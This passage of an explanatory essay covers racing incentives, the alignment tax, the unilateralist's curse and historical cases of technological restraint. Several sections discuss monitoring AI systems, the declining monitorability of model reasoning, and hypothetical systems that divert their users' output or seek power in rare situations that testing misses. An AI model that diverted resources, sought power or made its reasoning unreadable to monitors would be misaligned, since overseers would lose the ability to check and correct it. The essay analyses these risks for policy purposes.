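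The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both participants had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the model (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

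The experiment gives some support to the idea that people match a rival's risk-taking, but it cannot show how strongly AI companies do so. The session took about 20 minutes, and the largest possible bonus was £5. There were no regulators, customers or worried employees. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models play the same race, reports that the models follow more extreme policies than people do, so they would be poor substitutes for human participants in such studies.

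### The most optimistic developer decides

A group can also take too much risk when nobody in it is competing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who all want what is best for everyone and who can each take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They judge its value independently and make honest mistakes. A harmful action will happen if even one of them overestimates its value badly enough to take it.

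Let *p* be the probability that any one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one. The probability that at least one of *N* people does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For example, suppose the action's true value is −1 and people's estimates vary around that with a standard deviation of 1. A single judge has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four judges, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with nine, roughly the number of developers near the AI frontier, it is 79%. This happens even though nobody in the group is biased or selfish, because the most optimistic judgement determines the outcome, even if the average judgement is very good.

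Real AI developers do not judge independently. They read much of the same research and can learn from one another's tests, so their mistakes will overlap. This makes the chance that at least one goes ahead lower than the formula gives. But shared evidence does not help if it misleads all of them.

Rational agents can partly correct for the curse. Each can reason that its own decision matters only if all the others have decided against acting, which is evidence that its estimate is too high. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the possible values average zero and the agents' errors are as widely spread as the values. They calculate that two agents should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, expresses doubt that people could often carry out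 such calculations. It suggests the simpler rule of deferring to laws or customs that take the decision out of individual hands, and points out that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias.

The curse and the race can make each other worse. In a stag hunt, everyone may be willing to hold back as long as the others do. If one developer wrongly concludes that its next system is safe and goes ahead, rushing becomes the others' best response. One person's mistake about a rival can have a similar effect. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told his colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and this set off the British atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated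 the German threat.

Critics question how much of a curse the unilateralist's curse is. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating it as a flaw that affects any group of agents, however they reason. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly favour their principle of conforming to the group. That is a fair reason not to apply the principle to everything, since many valuable ideas began with someone who ignored the majority, but it is less reassuring when the action could end civilisation.

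### What keeps other industries safe

Competition does not always drive safety down. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) observes that drug companies also gain by being first, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety. He suggests that customers, regulation and legal liability may have set a high enough minimum standard. Similar forces could act on AI companies, and he warns against expecting abstract models to predict what happens in the "concrete mess of social and political reality."

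In the race model, such a floor can make both teams better off. When two fully hostile teams raced with μ = 1, each chose a safety level of 0.5. If a regulator required at least 0.9, both would choose exactly 0.9, and the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to 10%. Each team would win as often as before, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.45. If the winner instead had to pay a penalty worth half the prize after a disaster, the equilibrium safety level would rise from 0.5 to about 0.83. Developers in such a race therefore have a selfish reason to want rules, as long as the rules bind their rivals too.

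Carlsmith gives two other reasons why developers might be more careful than the models imply. First, a catastrophe would harm the developers themselves, perhaps immediately, whereas a company that emits carbon bears little of the harm from climate change. Second, a system that obviously ignores its users' wishes is not worth much, so even a reckless company will test its products and fix the faults it finds.

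He also explains that both reasons have limits. The risk from any single release may be small enough for a company to accept, even though many such releases by many companies add up to a large risk. Some people will knowingly risk their lives for power, glory or their country. Tests reveal only the faults that appear during testing, and companies would find it hard to resist releasing a system that performs very well in the laboratory but would seek power in some rare situation. Some developers may also operate where no regulator or court can reach them.

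The comparison with medicines is also weakest for the worst outcomes. A drug that harms patients leaves survivors who can sue, and its maker can lose billions. Nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that ended civilisation, so a floor for AI would have to work mainly through rules that apply before a company goes ahead. In his later essay on restraint, Carlsmith proposes that AI companies whose work might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party has certified the case. That is vastly more than they have to do now, he says, and a national law like this would still leave foreign competitors free to go ahead.

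## What it costs to choose the safer design

Foreign competitors gain more from a safety law that does not bind them when the alignment tax, the extra cost of a safe design, is higher. Few people will go to much trouble to avoid a safe design that costs 2% more than the best unsafe one, but many will if it costs ten times as much, and they will keep looking for ways around any rule.

### How a gap in efficiency grows

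The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote the Arbital essay, combines its measures of efficiency and safety in a simple model. If output is proportional to efficiency, and safety is the share of output that the user keeps, then the user receives efficiency × safety.

Suppose a safe system has an efficiency of 0.8 and diverts nothing, while an unsafe one has an efficiency of 1 and diverts a tenth of its output. The user gets 0.8 from the safe system and 0.9 from the unsafe one, so a selfish user will knowingly choose the unsafe one. An employer makes a similar bargain when it offers a manager a share of the profits in return for harder work. If the safe system's efficiency is only 0.1, a selfish user will accept an unsafe system that diverts up to 90% of its output.

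The gap also compounds, because people reinvest what their systems earn. If safe investments grow at a rate *g* and unsafe ones are *k* times as productive, the unsafe ones grow at *kg*. After *t* years, the ratio of unsafe to safe resources has risen by a factor of

e^((*k* − 1)*gt*)

Christiano estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage in today's world would multiply relative influence by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade, depending on whether one compares it with average economic growth or with the return on other investments. He does not state the rates, but 3.8% a year, a plausible figure for world growth, gives a factor of about 31, and 7.7%, a plausible return on capital, gives about 1,020. If unsafe systems held 0.1% of the world's resources at the start, their share after ten years would be about 3% at the lower rate and half at the higher one.

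With a 10% gap, the unsafe system is only 1.11 times as productive, and at the same two rates its relative influence grows by 4% to 9% in a decade. That influence would take between 80 and 160 years to double, which leaves time for laws and institutions to respond. This helps explain Christiano's guess that society could probably handle a 10% gap but not a tenfold one. He concludes that raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10% to 90% is worth more than raising it from 1% to 10%, and that researchers need not insist on the last few per cent.

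The larger numbers depend on the strong assumption that unsafe investments could grow at 38% or 77% a year for ten years without running short of energy, materials or customers. The model also describes systems that divert resources gradually. A system that could cause a catastrophe within a week would not need a decade of compound growth, and Christiano accepts that many unsafe systems may not fit his model.

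### Why alignment may never come free

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, thinks safe systems will probably remain at a disadvantage, partly because they are more complex. A system that serves human values needs some way of working out what people want, or a connection to a human controller, and its developers have to design, maintain and defend that extra part. An attacker could deceive the controller, for example. A system designed only to make as many paperclips as possible doesn't have this weakness.

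Aligned systems could also fall behind if they wait for people to decide how they may safely improve themselves or merge with other systems, since unaligned ones have no reason to wait. After every redesign, a careful developer has to make sure that the new version is still aligned, while a careless one only has to check that it works. Wei Dai thinks that safe and competitive systems almost certainly exist among all possible designs but will take far more time and money to build, for many "messy" reasons that no theorem is likely to capture.

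Christiano replied that he had never hoped for alignment without extra work, only for extra work that grows more slowly than the research it accompanies. Suppose safety work grows with the square root of the research, and 100 units of research need 10 units of safety work. A programme a hundred times larger would need only 100 units of safety work, so safety work would fall from 10% of the research to 1%. Wei Dai objected that methods for making techniques A and B safe individually may not work for a system that combines them. Christiano expected that they often would, and planned to work through the combinations people were most likely to use, though he saw little chance of success without new concepts.

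The argument from complexity is easier to answer than the argument from delay. Today's language models weaken it, because the same training text that makes them capable also lets them learn a great deal about what people want. An unsafe system could also have complex goals, since training could leave it with a complicated mix of aims that nobody chose.

### Whether the tax grows with capability

Christiano himself notes that human involvement becomes a larger handicap as AI gets cheaper relative to human labour. If a person spends $10 worth of time checking each job an AI system does, that $10 becomes a larger share of the job's total cost as the AI gets cheaper.

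| Cost of the AI's work | Cost of the human check | Efficiency of the checked system |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | 91% |
| $10 | $10 | 50% |
| $1 | $10 | 9% |

The check is equally good in every row, but the gap grows from one that society could probably handle to one that it probably could not. The delay may grow even faster. *Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023) contrasts the milliseconds an AI system might take to make a decision with the weeks an organisation needs to discuss its results and decide what to do, and a week is about 600 million times as long as a millisecond.

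A developer could have people check only one job in a hundred, which would bring efficiency in the last row of the table back to 91%. That may be enough to catch frequent small faults, but it would probably miss a single disastrous act. AI systems could do the checking instead, since their cost falls along with the cost of the work they check. But somebody then has to make sure the checkers are trustworthy, and checking every job still uses compute. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes automated monitoring of GPT-6 Astra, a model the company released that September, as having a "significant compute cost".

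Limits on autonomy probably also reduce an AI system's usefulness more as it becomes more capable. A system that can work reliably for only ten minutes loses almost nothing from a rule that it must stop every hour and ask for permission, but one that could finish a month's work overnight would lose most of its value. Nielsen expects personal assistants, trading systems and military robots to work better with more freedom to act, and thinks markets reward this more than they reward safety. Proposals to permit only tool-like AI would face the same pressure. Limits on access reduce usefulness less than limits on time, because a system that writes software doesn't need the company's bank account, however capable it becomes.

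Developers currently give up little by keeping a model's reasoning readable, but that could change suddenly. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which lets a person or another program search it for signs of bad intent. Writing out the steps also helps the model reach the right answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to grade the reasoning of several frontier models on hard tests. The grader judged whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The models did well, but the researchers warned that changes in training or design could take this safeguard away. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

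That report does not estimate what developers would lose by keeping a model's reasoning readable. The loss would become clear if a model whose reasoning people could not read performed much better, because developers would have to give up that improvement to keep the safeguard.

### When safety work pays for itself

Some safety work makes a product better. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that a system is more useful to its developer when it does what the developer intends, and that the same techniques often both reduce risk and increase usefulness. The tax on techniques that do both is negative, so companies have a commercial reason to adopt them.

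Early measurements found that alignment training reduced models' performance on some tasks. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of this loss, called the alignment tax, back to 2021. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which training on human feedback made models worse at tasks including translation and reading comprehension.

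*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest measured losses in capability from safety training. The researchers took a model that others had already trained to reason through hard problems, and trained it further on 1,000 examples of how to refuse harmful requests. One set of examples contained short refusals, and another contained refusals with long reasoning. They then tested the model on mathematics, science and 1,000 harmful questions.

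| Stage of training | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model almost harmless but worse at reasoning than it had been before it learned to reason. This training took only about ten minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of the sacrifice was in performance. Training on reasoned refusals reduced accuracy much less but left the model giving harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. It also lowered another model, LIMO-32B, by eight points on a test of advanced science without making it any safer.

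Huang and colleagues used a simple method that trains for safety last and does nothing to protect the skills the model has already learned. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train for safety and reasoning together. Each training step moves the model's parameters in some direction. If the step that would improve safety points partly against the one that would improve reasoning, their method removes the conflicting part. For example, if reasoning improves in the direction (1, 0) and the safety step is (−1, 2), the safety step becomes (0, 2). They report safer models with no loss of general reasoning, at sizes from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

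The mathematical guarantee holds only approximately, for small steps. The method also doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because the part it removes would have made the model safer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that severe conflicts can hold back safety training, and choose reasoning examples that conflict with it as little as possible.

Other results suggest the tax depends heavily on method. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) calls the tax a design choice and reports that better selection of training data eliminated it between two generations of the Qwen models. It also finds that models with wider internal layers have a smaller tax or none, which suggests this kind of tax could fall as models grow. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's early training to improve its later behaviour, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. In small experiments,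 the method in *Emergent Alignment* (2026) made the final stage of training take about 3% longer.

These results come from researchers testing their own methods, and the measurements are narrow. Sun and colleagues' formula counts any improvement in reasoning as a tax of zero, so it cannot show a negative tax. Math and coding tests can also miss a real tax, because their questions rarely trigger a model's safety training.

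In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) looked for a loss of helpfulness from safety training, using questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. They compared four models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed, and had another model judge which answer was more helpful. They asked the questions in English and five other languages. Safety training generally reduced helpfulness more outside English, and speakers of the other languages often got weaker protection as well. On two of the three sets of questions, refusals explained little of the loss, because the safety-trained models did answer, but often with less usable or less complete information.

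OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. If OpenAI's tests are sound, this is good evidence that a company can improve both at once. But because the comparison is with an older model, it doesn't measure how much performance was lost to the safety work. To measure that, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with the best version of Astra it could have built without the safety work.

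Krueger dislikes the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer who pays the tax will get an aligned system. He thinks people who talk of a negative tax overlook the cost of finding out whether a system is safe. A figure of 3% extra training time doesn't include the cost of six months of testing, or of abandoning a profitable system that fails the tests.

Companies will do profitable alignment work without outside pressure, so the best unsafe design on the market will already include it. The extra cost of the safer design comes from turning a system that behaves well enough to sell into one that people can trust with great power, and none of these measurements covers that step.

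### How partial safety could raise the total risk

A system made just safe enough to sell may leave society worse off than one too unsafe to use. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. A developer won't release a very badly aligned system, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. Releasing a very well aligned system is good for nearly everyone. Between these extremes, the risk is low enough for the developer to accept but too high for society, which would suffer most of the harm.

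Suppose that releasing a system would gain its developer 1 and society as a whole 3, and that in a catastrophe the developer would lose 10 and society 1,000. The developer gains from release if the risk is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 0.3%. If alignment work cuts the risk from 50% to 5%, the developer will release the system, and society's expected loss will rise from 0 to 47. Krueger, who calls the same problem the ditch of danger, gives the example of a system that would earn its maker a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

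The argument assumes that the developer judges the risk fairly well, bears little of the harm, and would otherwise hold the system back. Competition can make the last assumption false. If fear of a rival would lead the developer to release the system even at a risk of 50%, the same alignment work cuts society's expected loss from 497 to 47. Rules can also remove the valley. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that let a regulator block a release, and tighter security to stop reckless groups from stealing a model. In the example, a licence that required a risk below 0.3% would be enough. They still regard alignment work as extremely valuable, and want governments to make sure it does not stop halfway.

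Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, present a more sweeping argument against safety measures, which they offer as a puzzle. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb but would not prevent the fall, so it would only make her fall from higher up. The argument about AI has the same form:

1. AI will certainly cause a serious failure, such as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
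2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four claims are true, people should not make AI safer. The first is the hardest to accept. Cappelen and his co-authors defend it by arguing that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment. They also argue that each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, while causing harm takes no precision. Even if safety and danger grow together, they add, danger will sometimes be ahead.

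These are good reasons to expect that safety will never be perfect, but they do not make failure certain. If the hazard rate falls fast enough, the chance of never having a failure stays above zero. Whether a safety measure is worthwhile then depends on how likely failure is and how much damage it would do. Suppose that an early failure would do 10 units of damage and a later one 100, and that without the measure the early failure is certain. The measure is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of ever having a failure to below 10%, but harmful if it only cuts it to 95%. The argument is a serious objection to measures that merely delay a failure, but has less force against those that also limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues accept that fixing handles to the cliff, which would help the climber and also slow her fall, could be a great idea.

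The analogy also assumes that the first failure changes what happens next. A fall ends the climb, but after an AI accident, developers might continue towards a larger one, and the early deaths would add to the later ones. Cappelen and colleagues recognize this problem with an example. If a terrorist is certain to destroy a town and a city whatever anyone does, it is clearly right to save a village he would have destroyed first, even though this makes his first attack bigger. They answer that nobody can be sure of a final AI catastrophe, since a superintelligent system might ignore humanity. That is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with their first premise, which is that a smaller disaster is certain.

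Early failures can be useful warnings. Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft released its Bing chatbot without using existing methods to make it less blatantly misaligned. Its behaviour made more people aware of misalignment and did little harm. But developers can look for failures in controlled tests and publish what they find, which gives some of the same warning without exposing the public to the failures.

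Nielsen objects to alignment as a goal for a different reason. In a talk, he argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligent AI would give to whoever controls it, or to the AI itself if nobody does. Deep knowledge is hard to separate into helpful and harmful parts. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped produce modern electronics and medicine, but also nuclear weapons. In his view, alignment work makes AI easier to sell, which brings more powerful systems sooner. It also leaves the world just as vulnerable to what people could do with them. He adds that safeguards are cheap to remove, since the retraining in Esvelt's experiment cost only a few hundred dollars. He would rather see more effort go into preventing the spread of dangerous technologies, which the market does not pay for.

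This case assumes that AI would advance much more slowly if researchers outside the companies stopped working on alignment. Companies have a commercial reason to do the work that makes their products useful, so a boycott by outsiders might slow them only a little. Guest and colleagues have a similar worry but draw a narrower conclusion. They advise public funders to support the work that reduces large-scale risk the most relative to the usefulness it adds, partly because companies are more likely to neglect it.

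A reader who replied to Nielsen's talk suggested aligning a powerful system so that it would not develop technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. That would help only if the system's owner wanted the restriction and nobody removed it. The reader also pointed out that AI might cause a catastrophe without any new technology. If ordinary robots came to run most of the world's infrastructure, they could together deprive people of food and other basic needs. Alignment would address that danger directly, even if it did little to stop somebody from engineering a virus.

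## Technologies whose more dangerous versions were left unbuilt

Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the history of other technologies often contradicts the claim that somebody will always build the more dangerous design. Some possible machines are worthless, so nobody needs a treaty against them. But Grace also lists technologies that she guesses are valuable and that people have held back for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

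Progress can be slow even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces pushing them are weaker than many suppose.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for three cases. Geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held up the experiments it would need. Some countries gave up nuclear power worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year, which could also have saved 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines could have saved 100,000 to 1 million lives and $1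 trillion to $10 trillion in the Covid-19 pandemic.

A drug company that ran such a trial would have kept only a small part of the trillions, because most of the benefit would have gone to the public, whereas an AI company can sell what it builds. AI Impacts calls the other cases on its list plausible but has not investigated them. How relevant any of these cases is to AI depends on why people held back.

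### Nuclear bombs above 50 megatons

On 30 October 1961, a Soviet aircraft dropped a hydrogen bomb over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. It exploded with the force of about 50 million tons of TNT, more than 3,300 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody has exploded a more powerful bomb in the 65 years since.

Nuclear bombs more powerful than any ever tested were physically possible. The Soviet Tsar Bomba was designed to yield 100 megatons, but the physicist Andrei Sakharov had part of its uranium replaced with lead to halve the yield and reduce the fallout. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes even larger American plans in *An unearthly spectacle* (2021). In 1954, Edward Teller told a government committee that his laboratory was working on bombs of 1,000 and 10,000 megatons.

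One possible explanation for the limit is that larger bombs were poor weapons. A bomb's weight grows roughly in proportion to its yield, but the radius of a given level of blast damage grows only with the cube root of the yield. By Wellerstein's figures, a 10-megaton bomb does medium damage out to 9.4 miles and a 100-megaton bomb out to 20.3 miles. The larger bomb therefore damages about 4.6 times the area for ten times the weight. Ten 10-megaton bombs could damage more than twice as much area as one 100-megaton bomb, and they would be easier to deliver.

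The other explanation is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere. It allowed underground tests, but the fireball of a 50-megaton bomb has a radius of about 3 miles, too large for any hole people could dig. Wellerstein says the United States could have either the treaty or the superbombs. In March 1963, its defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had formally asked for the most powerful bomb a B-52 could carry. A few months later, he told Congress that the country had "no great interest" in such weapons.

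The treaty stopped the tests but did not forbid building an untested bomb, and American laboratories said they could supply one of 50 megatons. The Defense Department still privately thought that very large bombs would be much better at destroying deep bunkers. For about a decade, the United States also kept special bomb casings ready in case the Soviet Union broke the treaty. Neither country went ahead, probably mainly because smaller warheads met nearly all their military needs. France and China did not sign the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but neither came close to 50 megatons. This is only modest evidence that the treaty was unnecessary, because their programmes were younger.

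Stopping at 50 megatons did little to make nuclear war survivable. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up the largest weapons but built tens of thousands of smaller ones. The total yield of the American stockpile peaked in 1960 at about 20,000 megatons, 400 times that of the 50-megaton bomb the Soviet Union tested.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. President Richard Nixon had already ended the United States' offensive programme in 1969. The country gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons and because diseases are slow to act and hard to confine to an enemy. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would also have helped weaker countries more than it helped the United States.

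The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that looked civilian. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when the senior scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

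The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and weapons laboratories can look much like vaccine laboratories. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet program Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans had stopped their own weapons work. That false belief helped keep the Soviet program going, as distrust can in a stag hunt. An agreement on AI would need better verification to avoid the same problem.

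Grace includes biological weapons in her list of technologies held back, but adds that they may simply not be useful. Such lists can also be wrong because countries can hide their weapons programs. A list compiled in 1985 could have included the Soviet Union as an example of restraint. Most other members of the convention appear to have complied, but outsiders cannot be certain of this either.

### Cloned and gene-edited children

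Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Other teams have since cloned monkeys, and in 2013 researchers in Oregon made cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way the resulting person can pass on. Around 70 countries prohibit it, but in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment, which he had carried out in secret. A third edited child was born in 2019, and at the end of that year a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

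"Always" was more accurate here than it was for large bombs, because someone did break the norm. But no wave of imitators followed, even though many laboratories have the skills to do the same. Grace finds it striking that countries barely pursue human genetic modification, even though it could make them more competitive and they haven't explicitly coordinated to avoid it. But that advantage is speculative and would take decades to arrive, and nobody knows how to edit embryos reliably for complicated traits such as intelligence. Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can already avoid it by testing embryos, so they lose little when a country bans editing.

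The norm now faces more commercial pressure. In 2025, the American company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. Earlier that year, three professional and industry bodies in cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year international moratorium. Since 2015, Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but a company could look for a country with looser rules.

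### Mirror life

Scientists are trying to prevent the creation of mirror life, which nobody can yet build. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but life almost always uses only one. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

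Such a bacterium might spread without much resistance, because immune systems, bacteria-eating microbes, and viruses that attack bacteria all rely on the shapes of molecules. It would find less food it could digest, but some nutrients have no left-handed or right-handed form. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala and colleagues (December 2024) judged that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), funders were asked in a 299-page technical report to commit to not supporting the work, and scientists were asked to pause it.

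Some of the people who issued the warning had wanted to build mirror life themselves. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave $4 million to a group that hoped to make mirror cells, and public funders in China and Europe supported related projects. The biologist Kate Adamala, the warning's lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a major NSF grant for mirror-cell research, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* (2026).

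Mint describes the result as a moratorium that has held. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) quotes Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium. Both accounts can be true, because scientists can stop without a formal ban. The scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and several American funders have said they will not fund it.

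Governments have begun to turn this informal restraint into rules. A US policy dated 20 July 2026 prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", experiments that could make biological agents more harmful. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, points out a footnote that extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. Institutions that break the rules could lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

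There is also some agreement between rival countries. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risks, reports that an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation jointly declared that nobody should ever create mirror organisms. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium. But no binding global ban exists, and many of the funding rules do not cover private work, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

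The hardest disagreement is about where to stop. Mirror molecules can be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and researchers want to keep making them. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make these molecules easier to produce but would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Fady told Ireland that he would rather nobody built one, but could accept its use outside cells if nobody then put it into a living organism. Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China, is working on a mirror ribosome and has called for more dialogue. Adamala argues that ordinary biology could provide every benefit of mirror biology, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of ‘Mirror Life’* (2025).

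Research with other aims is also making mirror life easier to build. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, reported a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell uses ordinary molecules, but the same skills would help someone assemble a mirror cell. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) reports that in 2024 mirror life seemed possible within 15 years, but that it may arrive sooner because of this work.

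The danger remains uncertain. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the bacteria would escape the immune system is weaker, and Fady wants laboratories to test whether they would. If the results were reassuring, some researchers might return to the field. The restraint is also less than two years old, and so far researchers have given up a distant goal, not an organism that someone could already make.

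### How advanced AI compares

The table shows what the dangerous version of each technology offered and how easily others could have noticed someone building it. The entries are judgements, and those for AI describe the situation in late 2026.

| Technology | Value to the builder | Who could build it | Visibility of the work | Cost of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs above 50 megatons | Low for most military purposes | Two states | Atmospheric tests were obvious, design work was secret | Low |
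| Biological weapons | Low for the United States, but high in the view of Soviet leaders | Many states | Low, with the Soviet programme largely hidden for about 20 years | Low for states with nuclear weapons |
| Cloned or edited children | Low so far | Many laboratories and clinics | Low until a birth | Low for most families |
| Mirror bacteria | Very low apart from scientific interest | Nobody yet | High for published work, lower for private work | Low if work on mirror molecules continues |
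| Advanced AI | Very high, in money and possibly military power | About nine developers near the frontier | High for large data centres, low for methods and results | Very high for a company or state that stops alone |

Mint attributes the restraint on mirror life to five conditions. Researchers agreed that nobody could contain the harm, and their community was small enough to coordinate. No commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, no state had staked its position on developing it first, and the pioneers could be persuaded to give up their own work. AI comes closest to meeting the condition of a small community, since only a few companies can train the strongest models. But commercial money pays for most of their work, and both the United States and China have companies near the frontier. Developers also disagree about how dangerous the next system will be.

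This supports the objection that most of the technologies Grace cites offered far less profit or power than AI does. A commenter in the discussion of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* makes a similar point about nuclear energy. The commenter expects politicians to find it harder to support strict rules for AI, because a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later. The four histories fit the objection well. The clearest failure of restraint was the Soviet biological programme, in which a government thought the dangerous version was worth having.

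Grace's best reply is that the benefit of building an AI system has to take into account the harm it might do to its builder. A superintelligent system that would probably destroy the world when given a task would be useless to its maker. People might still build one by mistake, but they would have no economic incentive to. She does not assume that everyone sees it this way, and grants that developers could misjudge the danger or benefit before the harm arrives.

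Military planners in both countries could do the same calculation and see that several smaller bombs were usually better than one large one. AI developers have no comparable formula for the risk of a new system, which leaves them open to the unilateralist's curse, in which the developer least worried about a system may build it even if the others hold back. Better evidence of the danger could therefore lead developers to leave such systems unbuilt, as happened with the large bombs, but only if it convinced the least worried among them.

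In three of the four histories, people could also get most of what they wanted without the dangerous version. Generals had smaller warheads, most families at risk of a genetic disease could use embryo testing, and chemists could make mirror molecules without mirror cells. AI sometimes offers a similar choice. A company that wants to discover drugs might do well with a specialised system that cannot act outside its field. A company that wants a system to run a business or do AI research would lose more by accepting such limits.

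The history of the large bombs also suggests that limiting size can move the danger elsewhere. If governments capped the compute used in a single training run, developers might run more copies of smaller systems, or use better methods to get more from each one. A cap could still help, since the smaller systems might be easier to control, but inspectors would have to watch more than the size of the largest run.

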